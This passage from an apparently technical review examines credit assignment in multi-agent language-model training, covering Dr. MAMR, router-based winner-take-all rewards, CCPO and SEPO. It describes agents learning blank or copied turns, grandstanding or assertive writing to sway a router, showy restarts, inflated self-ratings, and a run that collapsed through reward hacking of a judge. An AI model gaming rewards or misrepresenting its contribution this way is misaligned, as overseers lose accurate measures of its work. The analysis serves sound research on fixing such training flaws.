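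If both runs fail, with an advantage of −0.5, the pushes become −0.25 and −0.083, so training discourages the blank turn more. Zhang and colleagues write that in this case the shorter run "is penalized less", but their formula gives the opposite. They also mention an earlier analysis of GRPO that found the same pattern for length in tokens, where dividing by length favors short correct answers and long incorrect ones.

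The two effects can cancel. If blank and working turns both lead to success half the time, and half the attempts in the group succeed, the average update to each is zero, however many turns there are. The theorem compares only the sizes of two updates, so it doesn't by itself explain a bias toward blank turns.

A good plan can supply it. Suppose that after a good plan the pair succeeds 80% of the time if the reasoning agent stays blank and 90% of the time if it works, while the average over all attempts at the problem is 50%. The average pushes are

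- blank turn: (0.8 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.15
- working turn: (0.9 − 0.5) / 6 = 0.067

Training now favors the blank turn even though working would help. Without the division, the pushes would be 0.3 for the blank turn and 0.4 for working, so training would favor working. After a bad plan, with success rates of 20% for the blank turn and 30% for working, the pushes are −0.15 and −0.033, so the division strengthens the preference for working. The agent therefore drifts toward blank turns only if the effect of good plans outweighs that of bad ones, which could happen if the reasoning agent mostly leaves its turn blank when the plan already contains a solution.

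Zhang and colleagues found that in the first 20 training steps, dialogues with blank or copied turns consistently had fewer turns than the others. This supports a premise of their argument, but a blank turn can also cause a dialogue to end early, and easy problems may produce both idle turns and short dialogues. Their ablations test the argument more directly by training with and without the division.

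Agents may also do less in a team without any such training. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), Claude models built a classifier that decides which patients to treat for sepsis. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished system, notice harmful results and try to fix them. These three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in safety scores between teams and single agents, though the link was weaker in a second task.

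### What Dr. MAMR changes

Dr. MAMR removes the division by the number of turns but still divides by the number of tokens within each turn, which could have a similar effect. A blank turn is little more than its end token, so that token receives nearly all of the turn's weight in the training update. In a 200-token turn, each token receives one two-hundredth of the weight, including the first, where the model wrote something instead of stopping.

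The method also adds two terms to the advantage of each turn:

advantage of a turn = outcome + 0.1 × influence + 0.1 × restart.

The outcome term is the usual group-relative advantage. Zhang and colleagues rescale the other two terms to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so the influence term is negative for a turn with below-average influence. This term is meant to directly discourage blank turns, unlike the Agreer's removal credit, which is zero.

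For training, they use a measure of influence that takes less compute than the KL divergence. They calculate the probability the model assigns to the next turn as written, once with the earlier turn visible and once with it masked. Because chance wording in a single dialogue might make the result misleading, they convert every turn into a vector with a small language model, group turns across the sampled dialogues whose vectors are very close (a cosine similarity of at least 0.9), and average the influence over each group.

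A reasoning agent can get stuck on a mistake it made several turns earlier, and this problem may grow as the agents talk more. Dr. MAMR therefore teaches the agent to write a special marker, discard its previous responses and begin again. To compute the restart term, the trainer hides everything the reasoning agent wrote before the marker and checks whether the final answer becomes more or less probable. If the answer is correct, the restart earns +1 when hiding the old text makes the answer more probable and −1 when it makes it less probable. For a wrong answer, the signs are reversed. The size of the change doesn't affect the score.

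The paper's example of a successful restart is not convincing. The problem is to find the area of a quadrilateral whose corners are the points where two parabolas meet a circle. The reasoning agent finds the four points correctly, then says it will rethink from scratch and lists the same four points. The meta-thinking agent then calculates the area. Zhang and colleagues write that the pair would probably have failed without the restart, but the restart only repeated points that were already correct. It looks more like a show of rethinking, and it could still earn a reward of +1 if hiding the first list happened to make the final answer slightly more probable.

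### The sign of the influence term

As printed, the influence formula has the wrong sign for its purpose. It is

influence = log(probability of the next turn with this turn masked) − log(probability with this turn visible).

Suppose a turn makes the next one four times as probable as it would otherwise be. The formula gives that turn log(1/4) = −1.39 and gives a blank turn, which changes nothing, 0. The scaling keeps this order and the weight of 0.1 is positive, so the method, taken literally, would give the blank turn the higher advantage and reward an agent for not contributing.

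The most likely explanation is a sign error in the printed formula. The restart term subtracts in the same order, which is correct there because a restart should be rewarded when masking the old text helps. The reported results also fit the opposite sign for influence, since both agents' influence grew during training with Dr. MAMR and scores fell when Zhang and colleagues removed the influence term. The rest of this section assumes that they trained with the intended sign, so more influence means a higher advantage.

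### An average over similar turns

The influence measure in Dr. MAMR is removal credit with the next turn's probability as the outcome, averaged over paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues call it "Shapley-inspired", but Dr. MAMR masks only one turn at a time and never tests smaller teams as a Shapley calculation does. The averaging can reduce noise, but the result has none of the properties that define the Shapley value. The influences do not add up to the team's gain, and they are not in units of reward.

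The averaging also lets an agent claim credit for copying. A group can include turns by different speakers in the same dialogue, so a close copy can fall into the same group as the turn it copied. Suppose a plan has an influence of 1.4 because the next turn depends on it, while the reasoning agent's copy has an influence of 0.1. If these two turns form a group, each receives (1.4 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.75. The copy gets half the total, much as the Repeater did under the Shapley value on a frozen transcript, even though copying the other agent was one of the habits the influence term was supposed to remove.

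### Influence without correctness

The restart term depends on whether the final answer was right, but the influence term does not. In the ELLIPSE dialogue, the incorrect 2,520 probably had a large influence, because the model would have been much less likely to submit that number without it. When the answer is wrong, the outcome term lowers every turn's advantage by the same amount. If the outcome term is −1 and the incorrect calculation has an influence two units above average, the calculation's advantage is −1 + 0.2 = −0.8. A correct objection that the other agent ignored would have below-average influence and an advantage lower than −1.

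The influence term therefore rewards grandstanding, because a turn can earn credit by controlling what the partner writes next. For example, telling the partner to list all the divisors of 360 and check each one makes the next turn highly predictable, whether or not the divisors matter to the problem.

The low weight limits the damage when some attempts at a problem succeed and others fail, because the outcome term is then much larger. But if all attempts succeed or all fail, the outcome term is zero, and influence and restarts are the only sources of advantage. On a problem that the pair never solves, training therefore reinforces the most influential turns of failed dialogues.

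One possible fix is to reward influence only when it accompanies a good result. *MAGIC*, a multi-agent reinforcement learning method by Yu, Cong and colleagues, partly does this by using a gate based on the advantage to convert influence into reward selectively. Dr. MAMR's influence term has no such gate.

### What the ablations show

Zhang and colleagues trained versions of Dr. MAMR that each lacked one component. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter results on four benchmarks for these versions, ReMA, and a single model trained with GRPO.

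| Training method | AIME24 | AMC23 | Gaokao2023en | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. MAMR | 20.00 | 62.50 | 65.20 | 52.34 |
| With the division by turns restored | 13.33 | 55.00 | 63.64 | 47.85 |
| Without the influence term | 13.33 | 52.50 | 63.38 | 45.31 |
| Without restarts | 16.67 | 57.50 | 63.90 | 50.58 |
| ReMA | 13.33 | 50.00 | 57.92 | 42.58 |
| Single model with GRPO | 16.67 | 55.00 | 64.60 | 48.60 |

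Removing the influence term did the most harm, followed closely by restoring the division. Some of the differences are small, such as the fall from 20.00 to 13.33 on AIME24, which is two of 30 problems. The seven-point fall on OlympiadBench without the influence term is harder to attribute to chance, because that set has several hundred problems.

Without the influence term, the pair did worse than a single model on all four benchmarks, and with the division restored it did no better on any of them. The pair needed both changes to outperform the single model. With all its components, Dr. MAMR averaged 58.43 over seven benchmarks, against 55.08 for the single model and 51.97 for ReMA. Part of this lead may come from Dr. MAMR's initial training, which used examples written with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to teach it to restart.

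These scores make it unlikely that grandstanding overwhelmed the benefits at a weight of 0.1, though some may still have occurred. The growing influence of both agents doesn't show whether it did, because the term rewards influence, and Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the turns that gained influence were the ones that improved the answer.

They also tried a judge, a separate model trained to rate steps of mathematical reasoning. When they added its rating of each turn to ReMA's training, the run collapsed after about 30 steps. They attribute this to reward hacking: the agents learned to get high ratings without solving the problems. But the formula they print adds the rating to the ratio that GRPO uses to limit how far the model moves in one update, instead of to the reward. If they trained it that way, the collapse is little evidence about how judge ratings work as rewards.

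## Paying for being selected and paying for contributing

ReMA's two agents build one answer together. In other teams, several agents answer the same problem separately, and a router, usually a small trained model, picks one answer to submit. The verifier scores only that answer, so the correctness of the rejected answers is unknown during training. Ben-Gal and Tong study how to train every agent from this one score.

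The obvious rule gives the score to the agent whose answer the router picked and nothing to the others. Ben-Gal and Tong call this winner-take-all and compare it with shared reward and with contribution signals such as removal credit. A contribution signal is the team reward minus an amount that the agent's own answer can't affect.

### Two agents and a router

Suppose a router chooses between two agents' answers, picking agent 1's with probability 0.8 and agent 2's with probability 0.2. A right answer earns 1. Without agent 1, the router could only pick agent 2's answer, so agent 1's removal credit is the team reward minus what agent 2's answer would earn. The figures in the table are averages over the router's choice.

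| Agent 1's answer | Agent 2's answer | Team reward | Agent 1's winner-take-all pay | Agent 1's removal credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When both answers are right, winner-take-all gives agent 1 a reward of 0.8, although its contribution is 0 because the team would have scored 1 without it. When only agent 2 is right, agent 1 lowers the team's score by 0.8 but receives no penalty.

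These rewards measure contribution poorly, but they don't misdirect training here. Changing agent 1's answer from wrong to right raises each of the last three columns by 0.8, whatever agent 2 wrote. The columns differ only by amounts that depend on agent 2's answer. The rewards start to misdirect training when the way agent 1 writes also changes the router's choice.

### The reward taken from competitors

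Suppose agent 2 is always right and agent 1 is right half the time. The router picks agent 1 half the time if it writes plainly and 80% of the time if it writes assertively. The assertive style doesn't make its answers more accurate.

| Agent 1's style | Team reward | Agent 1's pay | Agent 2's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Assertive | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Under winner-take-all, agent 1 earns 0.15 more by being assertive, but agent 2 loses 0.30, so the team loses 0.15.

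Ben-Gal and Tong prove that this holds in general. The winner-take-all payments add up to the team reward, so an agent's pay is the team reward minus its competitors' pay. Training the agent on its own pay therefore pushes it in two directions at once, toward a higher team reward and toward lower pay for its competitors. The second push is the bias:

bias for agent i = −∇(expected pay of all the other agents),

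where ∇ is taken with respect to agent i's parameters. This formula measures how strongly winner-take-all rewards grandstanding. The bias is zero if the router's choice doesn't depend on what the agent writes.

The bias need not be harmful. Ben-Gal and Tong show that if the router's scores rise with the true quality of the answers, the bias pushes an agent toward better answers, more strongly than the team reward alone would. Winner-take-all is therefore most dangerous when tone, length or formatting sways the router.

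They also warn that the rule can favor risky answers over good safe ones. Their proof compares an answer that always earns 0.5 with a gamble that earns 0 or 1 equally often, under a router that leans toward answers with higher rewards. If the competitor always earns 0.5, the gamble raises the agent's expected reward from 0.25 to 0.31. The proof shows that winner-take-all rewards depend on more than average quality, but the gamble also raises the team's expected reward, from 0.50 to 0.56, because the router picks it more often when it earns 1.

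Ben-Gal and Tong compared winner-take-all with shared reward in eight small artificial systems where they could calculate the team's expected reward exactly. Winner-take-all ended with a lower expected team reward in all eight, achieving on average 85% of the possible improvement, against 99% for shared reward. They could not detect the bias statistically in language models solving math problems, so the case against winner-take-all rests mainly on the theorem and these artificial systems.

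### Why a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged

Removal credit avoids the bias because the amount it subtracts acts as a baseline. Let π(a) be the probability that the agent writes message a, and let g(a) = ∇ log π(a) be the direction that increases π(a). The proof has four steps.

1. By the rule for differentiating a logarithm, π(a) g(a) = ∇π(a).
2. The average of g over all possible messages is therefore Σ ∇π(a) = ∇ Σ π(a). The probabilities always sum to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero.
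3. If the baseline B is the same whichever message the agent writes, the average of B × g(a) is B × 0 = 0. If B varies for other reasons, such as what a competitor wrote independently, the same argument applies to each of its values.
4. The average of (R − B) × g(a) is therefore the average of R × g(a), which is the expected update under shared reward.

For example, an agent that says "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time might have g = 0.3 for "yes" and −0.7 for "no". The average is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0, so subtracting 5 from every reward changes nothing on average.

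Foerster and colleagues used the same argument for COMA's baseline. A signal is called gradient-correct if its expected update for each agent is the one that improves the team reward. Shared reward is gradient-correct, with or without a valid baseline subtracted.

A gradient-correct signal adds no individual incentive that an agent could game. In the example above, assertive writing lowers agent 1's removal credit from 0.75 − 1 = −0.25 to 0.60 − 1 = −0.40, and this drop of 0.15 equals the team's loss. Similarly, repeating another agent's insight or padding a message raises an agent's credit only if it raises the team reward.

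A gradient-correct signal does not fix flaws in the team reward. If the verifier accepts a lucky guess, or if the team reward comes from a judge that scores long answers higher, every gradient-correct signal trains the agents to exploit the flaw. Ben-Gal and Tong therefore call gradient-correctness a "minimal alignment property". It also doesn't guarantee fair credit, since a baseline can be wildly inaccurate and still be valid.

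When a critic supplies the baseline, subtracting its prediction from the actual reward keeps the policy gradient unbiased even if the critic is untrained, provided the critic can't see the agent's answer. Replacing the actual reward with a second prediction based on the answer removes that guarantee, because the agent could then earn credit by writing answers that the critic overrates.

The condition is also easy to break by accident. Deleting a message from a frozen transcript breaks it when later speakers have copied that message. Ben-Gal and Tong found a less obvious case in training that samples several answers per agent and compares them. The baseline for each answer excluded that answer but used the same agent's other answers. In 40 small systems, this produced a median bias equal to 17% of the size of the correct update.

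### One number per agent

One fixed number per agent can't always account for the value of every group, as the example of two speakers who each had half of a solution showed. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that it can only if each agent adds the same amount to every group it joins.

Overlap causes the same failure. If both agents in the routed pair are right, each earns 1 alone, so each agent's number must be 1. The two numbers add up to 2, but the pair earns only 1. In general, each agent's number must equal what that agent earns alone, so any overlap or interaction makes the sum wrong for some larger group.

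It works to assign each agent a separate contribution for each group it could join, defined as the group's value with the agent minus its value without it. Adding these contributions as agents join one by one gives the right value for every group, whatever the order. However, this requires n × 2^(n−1) entries for n agents, or 2,304 for a team of nine.

The Shapley value averages these entries into one number per agent. These averages don't determine the value of every group, but a training signal doesn't need to. Ben-Gal and Tong's proofs allow the trainer to draw the group at random, as long as the draw doesn't depend on the agent's answer. An average of gradient-correct entries is therefore also gradient-correct if its weights are fixed in advance. Whether the Shapley value is gradient-correct depends on how an agent's absence is defined.

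### Deleting an agent or averaging over its answers

One way to make an agent absent is to delete it, so the router chooses among the remaining answers. The other is to leave it in the team but average over everything it might have written. Ben-Gal and Tong call the first method removal and the second retention, and these correspond roughly to removal credit and replacement credit.

Suppose agent 1 is right 60% of the time and the router again picks it with probability 0.8. Agent 2 happens to be right. Deleting agent 1 would leave a reward of 1, while averaging over its answers gives 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.68. The two credits for agent 1 are

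- by deletion, 1 − 1 = 0 if agent 1 is right and 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 if it is wrong
- by averaging, 1 − 0.68 = 0.32 if it is right and 0.2 − 0.68 = −0.48 if it is wrong.

They assign agent 1 different contributions, but in both cases the reward is 0.8 higher for a right answer than for a wrong one, so the expected update is the same.

This agreement holds when the group is everyone else on the team. For smaller groups, averaging still gives the correct gradient because the whole team takes part. Deletion generally doesn't, because its credit depends on the reward of a smaller team, which training isn't meant to improve.

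This can train an agent to do the wrong job. Suppose a team combines its agents' messages, and agent 2 always supplies a formula. Agent 1 can supply either the same formula or a number that goes with it. The team's success rate is 0.5 with the formula alone, 0.6 with both the formula and the number, and 0.2 with the number alone or nothing, so the team does better if agent 1 supplies the number.

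The Shapley value by deletion averages what agent 1 adds to an empty team and what it adds to agent 2:

- formula: (0.3 + 0) / 2 = 0.15
- number: (0 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.05.

Training on these credits favors the formula because it would have been useful if agent 2 were absent. Averaging corrects this. If agent 1 currently chooses each option half the time, the team's expected success is 0.55. Every entry is then 0.5 − 0.55 = −0.05 for the formula and 0.6 − 0.55 = 0.05 for the number. Each option's Shapley average equals its entries, so training favors the number.

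All the entries are thus valid under averaging, but under deletion only the entry that compares the full team with the team minus one agent is valid in general. However, the trainer needs accurate averages to measure contributions properly. Ben-Gal and Tong propose estimating the averages with a critic that receives a random subset of the answers in each run.

### Where the noise comes from

Gradient-correct signals have the same expected update, so one can outperform another only by being less noisy. The noise in shared reward grows with the size of the team. *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) gives the approximate variance as

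variance = own exploration + (N − 1) × noise from another agent,

where N is the team size. To keep the error constant, a trainer needs a number of runs that grows in proportion to the team.

Ben-Gal and Tong split the variance of a gradient-correct signal differently, into three terms:

variance = what remains with the best baseline + baseline mismatch + estimation noise.

The first term is the same for all the signals compared. The second term, the mismatch, grows with the squared distance between the signal's baseline and the best one available. The third term includes the router's random choice and any error in estimating rewards that the verifier never returned. A contribution signal is less noisy than shared reward exactly when the sum of its second and third terms is smaller than the same sum for shared reward.

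The pair from the last example shows the mismatch. If we ignore how strongly each answer affects the parameters, the best baseline for agent 1 is 0.68 when agent 2 is right. Removal credit subtracts 1, which is a squared distance of 0.10 from that baseline, while shared reward subtracts nothing, which is a squared distance of 0.46. When agent 2 is wrong, both rules subtract nothing.

### Measurements on school math problems

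Ben-Gal and Tong measured the noise on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Three agents, each a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, wrote four answers per problem. The router picked one answer from each set of three, and training used only that answer's score.

Computing removal credit requires the rewards of answers that the router rejected. The first estimate, called doubly robust, predicts these rewards with a learned model and corrects the prediction whenever the router picks the answer. Dividing the correction by the probability of that pick keeps the estimate right on average, but it also multiplies the correction by 100 for an answer with a 1% chance of being picked.

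A second signal, the hybrid, drops this division from the baseline and predicts an answer's reward from the share of the other answers to the problem that reach the same number. The hybrid no longer measures contribution accurately, but it is still gradient-correct. The table gives each signal's mean squared update divided by that of shared reward, so values below 1 mean less noise than shared reward.

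| Signal | After 25 updates | After 150 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Hybrid | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Doubly robust removal estimate | 1.90 | 15.4 |
| Exact removal credit, with every answer graded | 0.26 | 0.48 |

Exact removal credit is much less noisy than shared reward, but the doubly robust estimate of it becomes 15 times as noisy once the router concentrates its choices and rarely picks some of the agents. Winner-take-all has low noise but is biased, so low noise alone isn't enough reason to choose a signal.

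The hybrid's benefit also depends on the training method. Dividing the advantages by their spread, as GRPO usually does, scales small signals back up and made the hybrid 1.92 times as noisy as shared reward. This is a serious limit on the result because GRPO is widely used.

### Training with three agents and with nine

Less noise did not improve training with three agents. Ben-Gal and Tong trained seven teams per signal for 500 updates. Average accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points with shared reward, 3.3 with the hybrid and 3.4 with the doubly robust estimate. All four predictions they had recorded about training beforehand were wrong. After the first five teams, the hybrid had appeared to beat the doubly robust estimate by 2.9 points (p = 0.007), but the difference disappeared when the last two teams, which were part of the plan, were included.

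They expected a clearer effect in larger teams. Before training, under a router that picks at random, a removal estimate based on agreement between answers was less noisy than shared reward. For one role, its noise was 0.41 times that of shared reward with three agents, 0.15 times with six and 0.09 times with nine.

Each nine-agent team had three untrained agents and three identical copies of each of two trained agents. The three copies of each agent received the same problems, router picks and rewards, but one learned from shared reward, one from winner-take-all and one from the removal estimate. The router again picked at random, which removed winner-take-all's bias. All three signals therefore had the same expected update and could differ only in noise.

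The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, with the number of collapsed copies in brackets. A copy counts as collapsed if it lost more than 5 points.

| Learning rate | Shared reward | Winner-take-all | Removal estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | +0.3 (0 of 10) | +2.1 (0 of 10) | +4.6 (0 of 10) |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | +2.8 (0 of 10) | +6.5 (0 of 10) | +4.9 (0 of 10) |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | −11.7 (4 of 10) | +2.4 (1 of 10) | +8.3 (0 of 10) |
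| 4 × 10⁻⁵ | −45.2 (6 of 6) | −10.9 (3 of 6) | −7.5 (3 of 6) |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵ | −58.4 (6 of 6) | −56.0 (6 of 6) | −49.7 (5 of 6) |

The pre-registered test covered the three lowest learning rates. The copy trained on the removal estimate beat the copy trained on shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons (p = 0.000075). It also beat the winner-take-all copy in 21 of 30, but this was not statistically significant. With each signal at its best learning rate, training on the removal estimate gained 5.5 points more than training on shared reward, though the 95% interval was wide, from 0.1 to 20.

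This is good evidence that noise in a shared reward can ruin an agent. But the design is close to a best case for removal credit, because the agents never read each other's work and nothing they wrote could influence the router. It therefore can't show whether removal credit stops grandstanding or free-riding.

### Does shared reward favor free-riding?

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) states the common view that shared rewards "can encourage freeriding". The baseline lemma appears to contradict this. If an agent's idleness lowers the team reward, the expected update under shared reward discourages it. If idleness doesn't change the team reward, as with the Agreer, the expected update neither encourages nor discourages it.

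Part of the confusion may come from economics, where free-riding arises because partners divide what they produce. Suppose one of three partners can raise output by 0.3 at a personal cost of 0.2. That partner's equal share of the gain is only 0.1, so the effort isn't worth making. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, concluded that free-riding calls for incentive schemes whose payments don't add up to the output. Shared reward in training is such a scheme because each agent receives the full 0.3. Agents also have no private cost of effort unless the trainer adds one.

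An experiment in *s³* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) fits this account. Each of four small language models held a private number, and the team succeeded if any of them submitted the complete sorted list. When each agent earned a reward only for its own correct list, sending its number helped only the others. Agents increasingly waited to read their teammates' numbers, many stopped sending altogether, and the team succeeded 13% of the time. With a shared reward, the success rate was 93%, and by the end of training, every agent broadcast its number exactly once in about 80% of teams.

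The two reward rules did about equally well in a second task, a maze search in which any agent could find the exit alone. Jha and colleagues trained only once per condition, but the gap on the first task is large, and the agents' behavior changed during training in line with the incentives.

Shared reward has also worked in larger teams. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained organizations of up to nine agents, all copies of a 120-billion-parameter model, giving every token the same advantage. The share of runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60%. But they needed large batches to manage the noise, and they doubt that the method alone would scale to hundreds of agents. They did not train a version with individual credit for comparison.

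So when agents do free-ride under shared reward, something else must explain it, possibly noise. Suppose an agent's work raises the team's success rate from 80% to 82%. The trainer would need nearly 800 runs with the work and as many without it for the difference to be as large as its standard error. With fewer runs, the behavior that training reinforces depends largely on chance.

How the trainer scales rewards can add to the noise. *Dr. MAS* (2026) considers teams whose agents are active in different runs. An agent that takes part only in hard problems has a lower average reward than the team. If the trainer subtracts the overall average, most of this agent's advantages are negative, and they cancel out only over many runs. *Dr. MAS* instead normalizes each agent's rewards using the average and spread of rewards from the steps in which that agent was active.

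Normalization can also bias the update itself, as ReMA's division by the number of turns does. The signal is then no longer gradient-correct, so the lemma does not apply.

Finally, an agent can become idle even when the update is correct and free of noise. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes how one agent can learn a useful policy first, and training then discourages a second from exploring because its attempts get in the way. Suppose the first agent succeeds 90% of the time alone, 85% with an unskilled helper and 97% with a skilled one. Helping initially lowers the team reward, so training teaches the second agent to stay silent before it has learned to help. Removal credit would not prevent this, because its expected update is the same as shared reward's.

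## Removing the Thinker, or asking the agents to rate each other

In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues tried two alternatives to shared reward on a simple team. A Thinker reads a math problem and writes some reasoning. A Solver reads both, then writes the final answer, which a verifier checks. In some pairings, the Solver was more accurate alone than with the Thinker's help.

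One alternative, CCPO (counterfactual credit policy optimization), bases the Thinker's credit on the effect of removing it. The other, SEPO (self-evaluated policy optimization), asks the agents to rate themselves and each other, and uses the ratings to adjust the verifier's score.

### What CCPO pays the Thinker

For each problem, the trainer samples four joint runs, each with new reasoning from the Thinker. It also samples four answers that the Solver writes without seeing any of that reasoning. In each run, the Thinker's credit is

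Δ = joint score − solo score.

This is removal credit with a re-run, since the Solver writes a new answer. The credit is 1 if only the joint answer is right, 0 if both answers are right or both are wrong, and −1 if only the solo answer is right. The solo answer can't depend on what the Thinker wrote, so its score is a valid baseline. Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the solo score reduces noise if it is closer to the best possible baseline than zero is.

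Their proof compares CCPO with an update that has no baseline. But the shared-reward training in their main experiment uses GRPO, which already subtracts the group's average reward. All four solo answers come from the same Solver working on the same problem, so they have the same chance of being right. The group average cancels whatever they have in common, and only luck remains. Suppose the Solver alone solves a problem three times in four:

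| Run | Joint score | Solo score | Shared-reward advantage | Δ minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | −0.75 | −1 |

Runs 1, 2 and 3 all succeeded, but CCPO reinforces only the reasoning in run 2, because the Solver happened to fail there when it answered without that reasoning. If the trainer redrew the solo answers many times, the last column would average to the shared-reward column, so on any one problem the raw CCPO signal is the shared-reward advantage plus noise. Using the average of the four solo scores in every run would remove the noise, but subtracting the group average would then cancel the whole correction.

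CCPO also rescales Δ, maps it to between −1 and 1, and divides it by the spread within the group. These steps change how much each problem counts. For example, when the Solver always fails a problem alone, its solo attempts add no noise to the signal. The reweighting might help training, but it doesn't make CCPO better than shared reward at distinguishing good reasoning from bad on a given problem.

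### Why the Solver needs a different reward

Removing the Solver would leave no answer to score. CCPO instead pays it a mixture,

Solver's reward = g × joint score + (1 − g) × solo score,

after standardizing each score by its running average and spread. The weight g depends on how much the Thinker has helped so far:

g = 1 / (1 + e^(−μ/σ)),

where μ and σ are the running average and standard deviation of Δ. The Solver is supposed to rely on the joint score when the Thinker helps and on the solo score when it doesn't. In practice g would rarely move far from one half. If the Thinker adds 5 percentage points to accuracy and Δ has a standard deviation of 0.5, then μ/σ is 0.1 and g is 0.52.

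The joint and solo scores come from two separately written answers, but the published formulas give one advantage for both without specifying which answer it updates. If the trainer updates only the joint answer, the solo score is again noise, because nothing in the joint answer affected it. If it also updates the solo answer, the Solver is trained to work alone, which shared-reward training of the pair doesn't do. This could make the Solver less likely to simply copy the Thinker.

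An earlier version of the paper also describes training three agents that vote, any of which the trainer can remove. Accuracy on LogiQA, a logical reasoning test, was 43.5% with shared reward and 45.0% with removal credit. One formula in that version multiplies the group-relative advantage by each agent's share of the positive removal credits. When the vote is wrong, the team scores 0, so no agent's removal credit can be positive. Every agent's advantage is then zero, so training with this formula never penalizes a wrong vote.

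### Accuracy with shared reward and with CCPO

Li and colleagues trained Thinker–Solver pairs from four base models. The table gives accuracy with shared reward, then with CCPO, and shows the number of questions in each test in brackets. It treats blank entries in the original as zero.

| Base model | MATH500 (500) | Gaokao2023en (385) | Minerva Math (272) | AMC23 (40) | AIME24 (30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
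| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0 → 61.0 | 43.9 → 41.6 | 13.6 → 14.7 | 20.0 → 35.0 | 6.7 → 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 → 53.4 | 38.7 → 39.5 | 16.5 → 20.2 | 25.0 → 35.0 | 13.3 → 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4 → 77.6 | 57.7 → 59.7 | 24.6 → 26.1 | 57.5 → 45.0 | 16.7 → 13.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.0 → 79.4 | 58.7 → 57.4 | 26.8 → 27.9 | 42.5 → 52.5 | 20.0 → 10.0 |

CCPO did better on MATH500 with all four models, by 5, 8, 11 and 7 of the 500 problems (1.0 to 2.2 points). Each score has a sampling error of about 2 points, so no single difference is convincing. CCPO's lead with all four models is somewhat better evidence, although it would happen by chance about one time in 16 if the methods were equally good.

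Scores on the smaller tests vary much more. *VAR-MATH* (2025) lists 40 questions for AMC23 and 30 for AIME24, so the drop from 57.5 to 45.0 on AMC23 is five questions. The gains with the other three models are four to six questions. On AIME24, the hardest set in the table, CCPO did worse with every model, and the total fell from 17 correct answers to 9. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of up to 6.0 points on AMC23 and 7.7 on AIME24, but below 2 on MATH500, when each of several 1.5-billion-parameter models was tested repeatedly. Li and colleagues trained each pair only once, and different training runs would add more variation.

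Including AIME25, CCPO produced 46 more correct answers than shared reward out of 5,028. The standard error of that difference would be about 45 if all the answers were independent, and somewhat smaller given that both methods were tested on the same questions. A real benefit of about one percentage point is possible, but these results don't establish it.

The comparison also gives CCPO more compute. For each problem, CCPO generates four Thinker messages and eight Solver answers, while shared reward with the same group size generates only four of each. Testing whether the credit rule helps would require giving shared reward the same amount of generation, for instance by using larger groups.

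### All three rules under GSPO

A second experiment replaced GRPO with GSPO (group sequence policy optimization). GSPO limits each update by how much the probability of a whole response has changed, instead of checking token by token. As *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out, it still subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's spread. The project page for CCPO and SEPO reports these scores:

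| Test | Qwen2.5-1.5B, shared | CCPO | SEPO | Olmo 3 7B, shared | CCPO | SEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 57.8 | 59.2 | 59.2 | 87.0 | 84.4 | 87.0 |
| Gaokao2023 | 46.2 | 47.0 | 46.5 | 73.3 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Minerva Math | 16.2 | 15.4 | 16.9 | 27.9 | 30.2 | 26.5 |
| AMC23 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 35.0 | 82.5 | 80.0 | 85.0 |
| AIME25 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |

In this experiment, CCPO does worse than shared reward on MATH500 for the first time, solving 13 fewer problems when the agents are Olmo models. Out of 2,454 answers per rule across both models and all five tests, CCPO got 2 more right than shared reward and SEPO got 4 more, so the experiment doesn't distinguish the three rules.

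### How SEPO uses the ratings

SEPO starts from a verifier score of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Each agent then picks a rating for itself and one for its partner from a fixed scale. The Thinker's combined score is

s = η × (its rating of itself) + (1 − η) × (the Solver's rating of it),

where η sets how much self-ratings count. The Solver's score works the same way. Dividing the Thinker's score by the sum of both scores gives its weight w, a share of the credit between 0 and 1. The bonus is w minus the average w over the group of runs on the same problem, a step called group centering. The agent's final reward is

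- 1 + 0.2 × bonus if the answer is right
- −1 − 0.2 × bonus if the answer is wrong.

A larger weight therefore means more credit after a success and more blame after a failure.

Li and colleagues call SEPO exploratory and claim no theoretical guarantee for it. The analysis below is based on the formulas, and they do not report it as a finding.

### When a higher self-rating pays

Suppose all four ratings are 0.5 and η is one half, so each agent has a weight of 0.5. If the Thinker raises its rating of itself to 1, its combined score rises to 0.75 and its weight to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.5) = 0.6. The extra 0.1 of weight is worth 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 after a success and costs 0.02 after a failure. If the team succeeds with probability q, and we leave centering aside for now, the expected gain is

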